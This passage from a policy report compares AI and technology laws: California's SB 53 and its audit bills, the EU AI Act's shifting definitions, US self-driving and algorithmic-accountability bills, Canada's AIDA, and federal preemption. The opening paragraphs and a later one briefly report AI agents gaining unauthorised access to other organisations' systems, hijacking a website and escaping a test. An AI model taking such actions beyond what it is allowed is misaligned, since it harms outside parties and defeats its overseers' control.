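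Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 covered none of these incidents, according to Mission Local. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

It is hard to say how well the rest of the law is working. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She added that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for reporting an incident when it passed. Developers send their assessments of the risks of using models internally to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, whereas the July 2025 draft would have made them public. The office's first annual summary of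 incidents, which will not name companies, is due from January 2027.

OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, now wants a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Safety may not be its only reason, because stricter rules could also burden its competitors, a possibility Fortune (2026) raised in August. Newsom's office responded to criticism of the veto by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". However, the yearly recommendations have to cover only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who and what the law applies to. They don't have to cover the definition of an incident, which failed first.

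### Audits come back

Within a year, legislators began to bring back some of what Wiener had removed. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 and Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 both dealt with independent assessment of AI. *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) describes how the two legislators advanced them together. Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026.

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 restores the mandatory audit. SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). They may charge the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. The law explicitly leaves developers free not to hire one. The main incentive to hire one is that a company facing a lawsuit can cite an audit as relevant,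 but not conclusive, evidence. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

The January 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), but the final law does not. Wiener made the same change to SB 1047 in August 2024, when he gave a proposed regulator's work to the Government Operations Agency.

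Senator Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called the law the first of its kind in the nation and credited the working group with the idea. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia.

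Stronger proposals arrived when the next two-year session opened in December 2026. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, announced AB 1 on 7 December. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. Senator Josh Becker and Bonta have proposed a separate bill to slow the most rapid AI advances through what *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (CBS News, 2026) describes as "speed limits".

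Newsom will not decide on these bills, because his final term ends in January 2027. Early in 2026, Wiener predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. The sequence so far is a yearly audit duty in 2024, one postponed to 2030, no duty, a voluntary scheme, and now a proposed duty again. The voluntary scheme may still be useful, since it should produce some of the qualified auditors that a compulsory one would need.

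### Did the veto improve the law?

SB 53 is easier to comply with than SB 1047 would have been. SB 53 lists what companies must publish, whereas under SB 1047 a court would have decided after a disaster whether they had taken reasonable care. Both bills are clear about which companies they cover. However, the signed law's definition of an incident is less clear than the July 2025 draft's because it has more conditions to argue about.

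SB 53 has done worse on fit. Legislators wanted the state to learn about dangerous events early, but the first large one fell outside the reporting rule. The law is also less adaptable than SB 1047 was, because no official can change its scope. Its workability is mixed, since developers can easily carry out their duties but the state, without audits, has few ways to check what they publish.

The veto led to the working group, whose report was the source of SB 53's requirement for a report on each model, its channel for the public to report incidents and its attention to risks inside the companies. The veto also made agreement easier, because former opponents could support a bill that followed an expert process. But the working group could have done its research while SB 1047 was in force. After its August amendments, SB 1047 also already contained much of SB 53, including published safety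 protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. Drafters could have reached something close to SB 53 by deleting clauses from SB 1047.

Lobbying better explains the cuts of September 2025. The working group had recommended independent evaluation and flexible definitions, but the amendments removed both the evaluation and the power to change the definitions. Those edits can't have come from learning what the experts advised. Some of the pressure may have been reasonable, since trade groups had real concerns about trade secrets and about deadlines for incidents that companies were still investigating, but the cuts went well beyond these concerns.

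Advances in AI and recent incidents explain the demand for tougher rules. Bauer-Kahan's remark implies that in 2025 the companies had not experienced any incident serious enough to meet the thresholds. A year later, autonomous agents were breaking into other companies' systems. Wiener and Calvin now call the veto a mistake, as does Alex Bores, who wrote New York's similar law. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have moved state policy forward by about two years.

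That estimate assumes the audits would have worked on schedule. SB 1047 would have required them from 2026, but the committee that drafted the 2030 date thought there were too few auditors to do them by then. An early audit might have been superficial, and it would have checked whether OpenAI followed its own protocol, which might not have covered agents escaping from a test. The stronger argument against the veto is that California could have begun in 2025 to train auditors and find faults in its rules. Instead, it may not have criteria for recognising auditors until 2028.

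## How did the EU AI Act change between its first draft and its final text?

After Britain's first vehicle bill and California's SB 1047 failed, lawmakers replaced them with new bills. The EU institutions instead revised the AI Act for three years, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 until it became law. They kept the basic design but changed the definition of AI in every major version and added rules for the models behind chatbots, which the first draft had not covered.

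| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2021 | The Council's Slovenian presidency proposes to exempt general-purpose AI |
| September 2022 | The Commission proposes a separate AI Liability Directive |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its version of the Act |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its version |
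| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| July 2025 | The Commission adopts guidelines on what counts as AI |

Much of the rewriting happened in the Council, whose presidency passes to a different country every six months. Slovenia wrote a partial compromise text, France a complete one, and the Czech Republic several more before the national governments agreed on a common position, according to the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022). Parliament then adopted its own amendments, and negotiators merged the versions in trilogues.

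### What counts as AI

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an "AI system", and the Act does not apply to most software outside that definition. The 2021 draft, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, defined an AI system as software that used at least one technique listed in an annex and generated outputs such as predictions, recommendations or content for goals that people had set. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems (programs that apply specialists' knowledge), and a broad group of statistical, search and optimisation methods.

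The Commission wanted the definition of AI to be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible", but it relied on a list of techniques, which fits poorly with that aim. It planned to keep the list current by using delegated powers to amend the annex. Most people who discussed the definition in its 2020 consultation had asked for something narrow, clear and precise.

Two examples help to compare the versions. The first is a bank's credit-scoring program that uses linear regression, an old statistical method for finding the weights that best fit past data. Suppose the program starts every applicant at 500 points, adds 10 for each year in their current job and subtracts 60 for each missed payment, so an applicant with four years in their current job and one missed payment scores 480. A computer chose the 10 and the 60 by fitting them to earlier borrowers' records. The second is a large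 language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. It learns to predict the next piece of text and can then write, translate or answer questions.

The 2021 draft covered both a bank's regression program for credit scoring and a language model. It counted statistical approaches such as regression as AI and listed credit scoring as a high-risk use, so the bank's program would normally have had to meet the heaviest duties. A company that offered the language model for general use would have had to do little beyond making sure people knew they were talking to a machine.

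In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency proposed that software should count as AI only if it worked out how to reach its goals by "learning, reasoning or modelling". The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) explains that Slovenia wanted to exclude traditional software that people don't normally regard as AI. A year later the Council deleted the annex and narrowed the definition further, to systems that use machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

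The Council described this as a narrowing because the definition no longer included the statistical group. But it brought most of the group back in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's articles. There it counted logistic regression, which lenders use to predict whether a borrower will repay, as a form of machine learning, along with Bayesian estimation and search and optimisation methods. The bank's program therefore still qualified as AI.

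The recitals excluded systems that only apply rules "defined solely by natural persons". If a loan officer had picked the 10 and the 60, the law would not have covered the same program, even though it would still have given the applicant 480 points.

Parliament dropped techniques from the definition of an AI system. In June 2023 it voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a version whose definition it had aligned with the OECD's, as GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers, reported. The new definition covered machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the legal publisher Chambers, calls this approach entirely different from the earlier ones. Both examples fell within the new definition, as did a good deal of ordinary software if the definition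 is read literally.

The final definition combines the two versions, keeping Parliament's "machine-based system" and restoring the Council's requirement that the system "infers" how to generate its outputs. It closely follows a definition that the OECD revised in November 2023 and that other legislatures have since copied. The recitals again exclude simple software and rules that people alone define, but include machine learning. The bank's program learned its weights from data, so it probably counts as AI.

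### Guidelines that reopened the question

The European Commission could not amend the final definition, but the Act required it to publish guidance on applying the definition. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements and treat the ability to infer as the main difference between AI and other software. Language models clearly qualify as AI, because the Commission uses them as an example of machine learning. A spam filter that has learned from emails people labelled as spam or not spam also qualifies.

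The Commission never mentions credit scoring, and its guidance on regression is ambiguous. The bank's program, like the spam filter, learned from labelled examples. But the Commission excludes systems that improve or approximate established optimisation methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods", along with any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. The passage on regression could exclude only software that makes such calculations faster, which a credit scorer doesn't do, or it could exclude regression itself. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a post on the law blog Data Protection Report, took the passage to mean that regression could fall out of scope and expected firms to welcome this.

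The difference matters to banks because credit scoring is a high-risk use only if the software is AI. A lender whose software falls outside the definition avoids the Act's duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. On the broad reading, a lender could avoid these duties by choosing regression over a neural network, though an unfair refusal would hurt the applicant just as much. The Commission also treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, which would make the oldest scoring methods the most likely to fall outside the definition.

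There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Anyone can see what the 10 and the 60 do, so regression avoids the opacity that was one of the main reasons for regulating AI. Lending and data protection laws also still apply. But legislators had not written this exclusion into the Act, and the Council had taken the opposite view in its 2022 recitals.

Other parts of the guidelines are also hard to reconcile. The Commission counts "search and optimisation methods" as AI techniques, but excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves. It also excludes some weather models that use machine learning to speed up a physical simulation. Data Protection Report found no obvious logic behind the examples, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reached a similar conclusion in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

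The guidelines also keep much of the 2021 wording. Their list of logic-based techniques, from "knowledge representation" to "expert systems", repeats the original annex almost word for word, although the Council deleted that annex in 2022.

| Text | What counts as AI | Credit-scoring regression | Language model offered for general use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Software using a listed technique | AI, high-risk | AI, few duties |
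| Slovenian presidency, November 2021 | Listed technique, plus learning, reasoning or modelling | AI, high-risk | AI, exempt |
| Council, December 2022 | System that infers, using machine learning or logic-based methods | AI, high-risk unless its output is purely accessory to the decision | AI, adapted high-risk duties to follow |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Machine-based system with some autonomy | AI, high-risk if it poses a significant risk | AI, with duties for the underlying model |
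| Final Act, 2024 | Machine-based system that infers | Probably AI, high-risk | AI, with duties for the underlying model |
| Guidelines, 2025 | As in the Act, with exclusions | Unclear | AI |

A language model counts as AI under both the 2021 draft and the final text. The draft's list of techniques also clearly covered regression models, whereas four years later it is uncertain whether they count. The 2021 list was probably too broad, but a bank's compliance officer could have applied it.

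The redrafting also changed who controls the definition, though less than it seems. The Council removed the Commission's power to amend the annex, which Boone had criticised, and the Commission then used guidance to propose exclusions. Guidance is weaker than an amendment because it isn't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the definition's meaning. But Parliament and the Council can't formally object to guidance, whereas they could have objected to an amendment.

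### AI without an intended purpose

The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by their "intended purpose", the use for which the provider offers them. This works for a credit scorer, but a general-purpose AI system doesn't have one purpose, because the same language model can write a poem or rank job applicants. The draft contained no rules for such systems.

Slovenia's text of November 2021 was the first to mention general-purpose AI systems, and it exempted them. It treated them as having no intended purpose in the legal sense, so releasing one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. One argument for the exemption is that the company that turns a model into a hiring tool knows how people will use it and can test it for that job. But that company usually cannot inspect the training data or correct the model's faults, so the exemption would have left the duties with businesses that had little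 control over the main component.

France reversed the approach when it held the EU Council presidency. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that member states discussed the French text on 17 May 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. The text defined general-purpose systems by functions such as image and speech recognition.

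The Council's final version gave general-purpose AI systems their own part of the law. If companies might use such a system for a high-risk task, its provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements. The Commission would first adapt those requirements through implementing acts (detailed rules on which national officials vote) within 18 months of the law's entry into force. Providers would also have to give information to companies that built products on their systems.

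To fit general-purpose systems into the original design, the Council proposed a legal fiction that would have treated their "intended purpose" as any possible high-risk use. A provider could have avoided all the resulting duties by stating in its instructions that nobody may use the system for high-risk tasks, provided it did so in good faith and had no strong reason to expect misuse. With careful legal drafting, most chatbot providers could have made such a statement.

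### After ChatGPT

National ambassadors unanimously approved this Council text on 18 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers adopted the text on 6 December without reopening it.

Parliament's delay turned out to be useful. Its committees had planned to vote in the first quarter of 2023 but voted in May, when millions of people had already used generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the Act, connects the rules on general-purpose AI to the rapid spread of generative AI.

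The Council had been working on general-purpose AI for a year when ChatGPT was released, but ChatGPT changed what negotiators thought the problem was. The Council had mainly wanted to divide responsibility fairly between the developer of a system and the companies that built on it. Parliament treated the underlying model as a source of risk regardless of how it was used.

Parliament called these "foundation models" and defined them as models "trained on broad data at scale" that people can adapt to many tasks (Inside Privacy, *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, 2023). Their providers would have to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law (eucrim, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*). They would also have to register each model in an EU database before release, and providers of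 generative AI would have further transparency duties.

The trilogues nearly broke down over the rules for foundation models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral, a French start-up, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, were building such models. The December deal set light duties for most models and heavier duties for the most capable ones.

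In the final Act, the provider of any "general-purpose AI model" must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of openly released models are exempt from some of these duties. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

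The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. A model that took 6 × 10²⁴ operations in initial training and 5 × 10²⁴ in later training passes the threshold, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵. The provider can still argue that its model is not dangerous enough to qualify, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is dangerous enough.

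The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. *Article 51* lets the Commission update the threshold by delegated act as methods and hardware improve. California set its compute threshold ten times higher and gave no official the power to change it. The European rule is more adaptable, and the Commission's power to designate other models partly addresses Newsom's worry that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

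The Act defines the systemic-risk threshold more clearly than the general-purpose category itself. It requires a general-purpose model to have "significant generality" and the ability to perform many distinct tasks competently, but doesn't say how many. The Commission had to explain when a model is general-purpose in a section of its second set of guidelines, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025).

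If the institutions had finished a year earlier, the law would probably have contained the Council's provisions, which providers could easily opt out of. Britain's vehicle law also benefited from advances in technology, but they came between one statute and the next. EU negotiators could take account of advances during a single procedure, so the AI Act did not have to fail to catch up with the technology.

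The slow timetable helped partly by luck, though, because ChatGPT made a major technical change public before Parliament voted. If ChatGPT had appeared in early 2024, after the deal, the same procedure would have produced a law that was already out of date.

### What stayed the same

Every version of the Act kept the 2021 proposal's risk tiers, which run from banned practices down to systems with almost no duties. Every version also treated AI as a matter of product safety. The Commission took this approach from the EU's New Legislative Framework, a common template for rules on goods such as machinery and toys.

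Under the template for high-risk AI, the process is roughly this. The provider decides what its system is for and checks whether that use is on the list of high-risk uses. If so, it manages the risks, checks its data, documents the design and makes sure people can oversee the system. It then usually assesses its own compliance, though some products need an outside body to do this. Finally, it attaches a CE mark, a label also used on toys. National authorities check products already on sale.

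The institutions made many changes within this structure. The Council extended the ban on social scoring to private companies. It removed three uses from the high-risk list, including police detection of deepfakes, and added critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance. It also exempted listed systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision, and the final Act has a similar exemption for systems that perform minor tasks.

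Some of the redrafting made the duties more realistic. The 2021 draft required training data to be "free of errors and complete", a standard no large dataset meets. The Council added "to the best extent possible", and the final Act kept the phrase. SB 1047's change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" was similar, and neither change required a bill to fail first.

Other changes reduced the information collected under the law. In the 2021 draft, a "serious incident" included one that might have led to death or serious damage. The Council limited the term to incidents that actually cause harm, though it added breaches of fundamental rights, and the final Act follows that approach. California's legislators made a similar cut in September 2025, and the attack on Hugging Face showed how much an incident rule can overlook when it excludes near misses.

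The Act kept its structure of risk tiers through all these changes. *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (the law firm Sidley, 2023) found that even Parliament's text "conceptually takes the same approach" as the proposal. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems but kept the tiers.

### Why the design survived

The simplest explanation is that the tiered design was good. The Commission had prepared it for about two years and received 1,215 responses to its 2020 consultation, most of which supported rules that varied with risk. The Commission compared the tiers with other options, including a voluntary label and requirements for all AI, and expected the tiers to protect people at a lower cost. Its internal review board rejected the first impact assessment in December 2020 and accepted a revised one three months later,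 so the design had faced some criticism before anyone outside the Commission could amend it.

Schuett pointed out that the tiers limited the harm from an over-broad definition of AI. The Commission still expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. Using the product-safety template also let governments build on existing procedures, testing bodies and inspectors.

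The EU's legal powers were also better suited to regulating AI as a product. The Commission relied mainly on Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which allows common rules so that goods and services can move freely between member states. Product rules fit that power easily, but a general law on the rights of people affected by AI would have been harder to justify. This is a reason to expect the same framing in any new draft, whatever its merits.

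The procedure gave the first draft a large advantage. The Slovenian presidency marked its changes on the Commission's text, with additions in bold and deletions struck through. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the official record of its amendments, sets the Commission's wording beside each proposed change. Both formats make it easy to edit sentences but awkward to ask whether the law should have a different structure. Ministers must also agree unanimously to adopt changes that the Commission opposes, except in the last stages.

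Changing the Act's structure would in practice have required the Commission to withdraw the proposal and start again. By 2023 the structure was entrenched, because starting again would have meant missing the deadline of the June 2024 European elections and every institution had publicly committed itself to the Act.

General-purpose AI is the best test of the two explanations. The draft Act regulated AI systems by their intended purpose, which suited general-purpose AI badly. In 2022 the Council tried to keep that structure by treating possible uses as intended ones. In 2023 negotiators gave up on this and wrote a separate chapter for general-purpose models. These models have no CE mark, the duties depend on the model instead of its use, and the Commission's AI Office supervises them rather than national inspectors. The original framing was therefore not entrenched enough to prevent a new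 one.

Because the EU amended its draft instead of starting over, it had to add the rules for general-purpose models as an extension to the original high-risk rules, and companies have to deal with both. If a software firm builds a loan adviser on someone else's language model, the model's developer has duties under the general-purpose chapter, while the firm has the high-risk duties. The firm never saw the training data, so it must rely on the developer for information about it. A new law might have divided these duties more neatly, although any law would have had to divide them somehow.

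Entrenchment explains more about how the Act treats people harmed by AI. Product-safety law mostly regulates the maker and gives the injured person little to do. The 2021 draft gave a person with an unfair credit score no right to complain under the Act. The Council added a right to complain to the authorities, and the final Act also includes a right to an explanation of some decisions. Both were useful, but nobody added a right to compensation, because the Commission had left that to another law.

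On balance, the risk tiers look well designed, since they survived a change in technology that nobody had planned for. The decision to base the Act on product safety law is more doubtful. That model fits a robot arm well but a credit score poorly, and the EU institutions never seriously reconsidered it after 2021.

### The liability directive that failed

The Commission proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have made it easier to sue when someone's fault caused harm through an AI system. In most European countries, a claimant has to prove the fault, the damage and the link between them. With AI, the link is often the hardest to prove because the claimant can't see how the system produced its output.

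Under the directive, a court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system that may have caused harm. If the claimant showed that the company had broken a relevant duty, that the breach had probably influenced the system's output and that the output had caused the damage, the court would also presume that the breach had led to the output unless the company disproved it.

If credit-scoring software wrongly rejected a borrower and she lost money as a result, an authority could fine the lender or the software's maker under the AI Act for using poor data. Under the proposed directive, she could have obtained the records and relied on the presumption in her own claim. It took its definitions of AI and high-risk systems from the AI Act, so doubts about whether regression counts as AI would have affected her case too.

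Governments did little work on the AI Liability Directive until the AI Act was settled, and the Commission withdrew the directive in 2025. Industry groups had argued that it would add more rules on top of the Act. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the directive, objected to the withdrawal.

The EU did update a related law, the Product Liability Directive, which now covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It does not require proof of fault, but it compensates only for injury, damage to property and lost data. A borrower who suffers a purely financial loss must still claim under national law or data protection law. No successor to the AI Liability Directive has appeared.

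## What happens to technology bills that keep returning without passing?

Unlike the AI Liability Directive, some failed proposals in North America have come back several times. Members of Congress have been trying to pass a national law on self-driving cars since 2017, a law on automated decisions since 2019 and a limit on state AI laws since 2025. Canada's government added a general AI law to a privacy bill that had already lapsed once, and the combined bill also failed.

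### Self-driving cars

US safety standards assume that a car has a driver, so they require equipment such as a brake pedal. A company that wants to sell a car without one needs an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer each year, far too few for a national fleet of driverless taxis.

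Two bills in 2017 would have raised this cap. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote in September, after a committee approved it 54–0. A Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, a month later. The cap has been in dispute since.

| Version | Exempt vehicles per manufacturer per year |
|---|---|
| Existing law | 2,500 |
| SELF DRIVE Act, 2017 | 25,000, rising to 100,000 |
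| AV START Act, 2017 (committee version) | 15,000, rising to 80,000 |
| Senate amendment, 2021 | 15,000, rising to 80,000 |
| House draft, early 2026 | 90,000 |

The 2017 House bill would have let one company put 275,000 exempt vehicles on the road over four years, compared with 10,000 under existing law.

State powers are a second source of conflict. In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates the vehicle and the states regulate the driver. This division works badly when software does the driving. A state can set its own standard for a part of the vehicle that no federal standard covers. The 2017 bills would have taken away most of this power over self-driving vehicles, although NHTSA had written no standards for the driving software. States would have kept control of registration, insurance and traffic law. Carmakers argued that they couldn't build a different car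 for each state. Opponents replied that, until NHTSA acted, nobody would set binding standards for the software.

The parties also disagreed about lawsuits. Both bills preserved the right to sue under common law, but several Democratic senators wanted to restrict arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. A passenger who accepts a taxi app's terms without reading them might otherwise lose the chance to sue after a crash.

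The Senate sponsors had little floor time, so they tried to pass AV START by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and several Democrats did. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, which made the safety objections harder to dismiss. The sponsors then tried and failed to attach their bill to larger ones, including a year-end spending bill. The House and Senate bills both lapsed in January 2019.

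Representative Bob Latta reintroduced the SELF DRIVE Act in 2020 and 2021 with much the same text. In 2021, Senators John Thune and Gary Peters offered AV START's exemption scheme as an amendment to a technology bill, but it was left out after opposition from trial lawyers and the Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers.

Later proposals changed more. The 2026 House draft would require companies to prepare a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. This goes further than the safety assessments in the 2017 bill. The AMERICA DRIVES Act of 2025 would let driverless trucks cross state lines. The 2017 bills had left out heavy trucks, partly to avoid a fight with the Teamsters, and including them added the union as an opponent.

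Carney (2026) continued the argument about lawsuits in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blaming trial lawyers as an industry that profits when people get hurt in crashes. Trial lawyers do have a financial interest in the outcome, but so does an injured passenger who wants a court to hear her case. The lawyers' lobbying also doesn't explain the dispute over state powers, which would remain even if they dropped their objections.

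### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019. It would have required large companies to assess their automated systems for bias, inaccuracy and threats to privacy, under rules from the Federal Trade Commission. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2022, 2023 and 2025. They thoroughly rewrote its scope definition in 2022 and have changed little since.

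| | 2019 | 2022 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Basic definition | A computational process that makes or facilitates a decision affecting consumers | Any system that uses computation whose result serves as a basis for a decision |
| What triggers the main duties | "High-risk" features, such as a significant risk of bias, sensitive data or monitoring of a large public place | Use in a "critical decision" about access to, or the terms of, services such as housing, credit, health care, education or employment |
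| Companies covered | Revenue over $50 million, or data on more than a million people, or data brokers | Similar size tests for companies that use the systems, and lower ones for suppliers |
| Publication | Company may keep its assessment private | Summary reports go to the FTC, which publishes some of the information |

In every version, the basic definition is broad enough to cover a landlord's spreadsheet, which uses computation and whose result can be a basis for choosing a tenant. The second row of the table therefore largely determines which systems the bill covers, as the list of high-risk uses does in the EU's AI Act.

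Three examples show how the rewrite changed the bill's coverage. The 2019 draft might have covered a film recommender, because such a system analyses people's preferences and arguably affects them significantly. The later drafts don't cover it, because choosing a film isn't a critical decision. A camera system that follows shoppers around a mall was high-risk under the 2019 draft because it monitored a large public place, but the later drafts cover it only if someone uses its output for one of the listed critical decisions. If a firm with $8 million in revenue sells software that ranks job applicants to large employers, the 2019 draft puts the duties on the employers, who can't see how the software works. The 2022 draft also covers the firm, because it includes suppliers with revenue above $5 million.

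The new definition is clearer, and its treatment of suppliers is more workable. It no longer covers the mall cameras, so whether it fits the sponsors' aims better depends on how much they still cared about surveillance. A company can now check a list of decisions instead of guessing what counts as a significant risk, but a harmful use outside the list goes unregulated until the FTC or Congress adds it.

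No congressional committee has marked up any version. The sponsors have been Democrats, Republicans controlled at least one chamber for most of the period, and privacy bills with wider support competed for committee time. Without a markup, committee members never had to apply the 2022 definition to a difficult case, as British MPs did with the word "monitored".

### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

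In November 2020 Canada's government introduced Bill C-11 to modernise the country's privacy law. The bill lapsed when the prime minister called an election in August 2021. In June 2022 the government introduced a successor, Bill C-27, which added the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), Canada's first attempt at a general law on AI.

AIDA's main duties applied to "high-impact" AI systems, but the bill left the criteria for these to later regulations. A company might not have been able to tell from the bill whether the duties applied to it, though breaking them could have brought a penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was larger. In its March 2023 companion document, the government expected the regulations to take about two more years. Ministers defended this approach as a way to keep up with the technology. It would have made the law very adaptable,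 but Parliament would have approved it without knowing which systems its main duties covered.

The definition of AI was also weak. It covered systems that worked at least partly autonomously and processed "data related to human activities" using a genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning "or another technique". The list of methods was nearly pointless because any method counts as another technique. The phrase "data related to human activities" might also have excluded a system that designs toxic chemicals, since its data concerns molecules.

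Critics also objected that AIDA covered physical, psychological and economic harm to individuals but not harm to groups or to democracy, and that it exempted most federal government institutions. They criticised its enforcement because the commissioner would have been an official in the department responsible for promoting the industry. Dozens of civil society organisations complained that the government had consulted too little before introducing the bill, and some asked ministers to withdraw it.

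The innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed extensive amendments in late 2023, after the committee hearings had begun. They replaced the definition of an AI system with one close to the OECD's, which covers systems that use a model to make inferences. They also listed seven classes of high-impact systems, covering hiring, access to services, biometrics, content moderation, health care, courts and policing, and added duties for general-purpose AI, which the 2022 text had not mentioned.

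These changes answered the most serious objection, that nobody knew whom the law covered. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that AI is not a unified class of technologies, and that policy meant to govern "AI" will therefore fail. Their premise is plausible, but the list of uses in the amended AIDA would have limited the damage from a vague definition, as the risk tiers in the EU's AI Act do.

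The committee never reached these amendments because its line-by-line review stalled on the privacy half of the bill. C-27 lapsed when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, the day Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign. An election followed in April.

The new government appointed Canada's first minister for AI, Evan Solomon. He said in 2025 that he would not bring AIDA back in its old form and warned against focusing too much on regulation. By the end of that year, the government had not introduced a successor AI bill. The amended text is therefore only a set of proposals that a later drafter could use.

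### Overriding state AI laws

Preemption is the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws to a tax and spending bill. The bill offered no federal rules to replace them. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding.

Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, describes the last attempt to save the proposed ban on state AI laws. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, both Republicans, agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images. Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate, adding that the states had done so. Senators, including Cruz, then voted 99–1 to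 remove the provision.

Another problem was that the compromise would have blocked laws that burden the use of AI, wording that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expected to produce many lawsuits. The campaign group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Some of them regulated self-driving cars, so the Senate nearly settled part of that older dispute as a side effect of a tax bill.

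That September, Cruz published a framework that still aimed to prevent "burdensome" state rules, as Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) reported. In December, supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributed both defeats to the sponsors wanting to remove state rules without a meaningful federal standard to replace them.

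President Trump then tried to do part of this by executive order. In the order, signed on 11 December 2025, he set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal grants.

### The June 2026 draft

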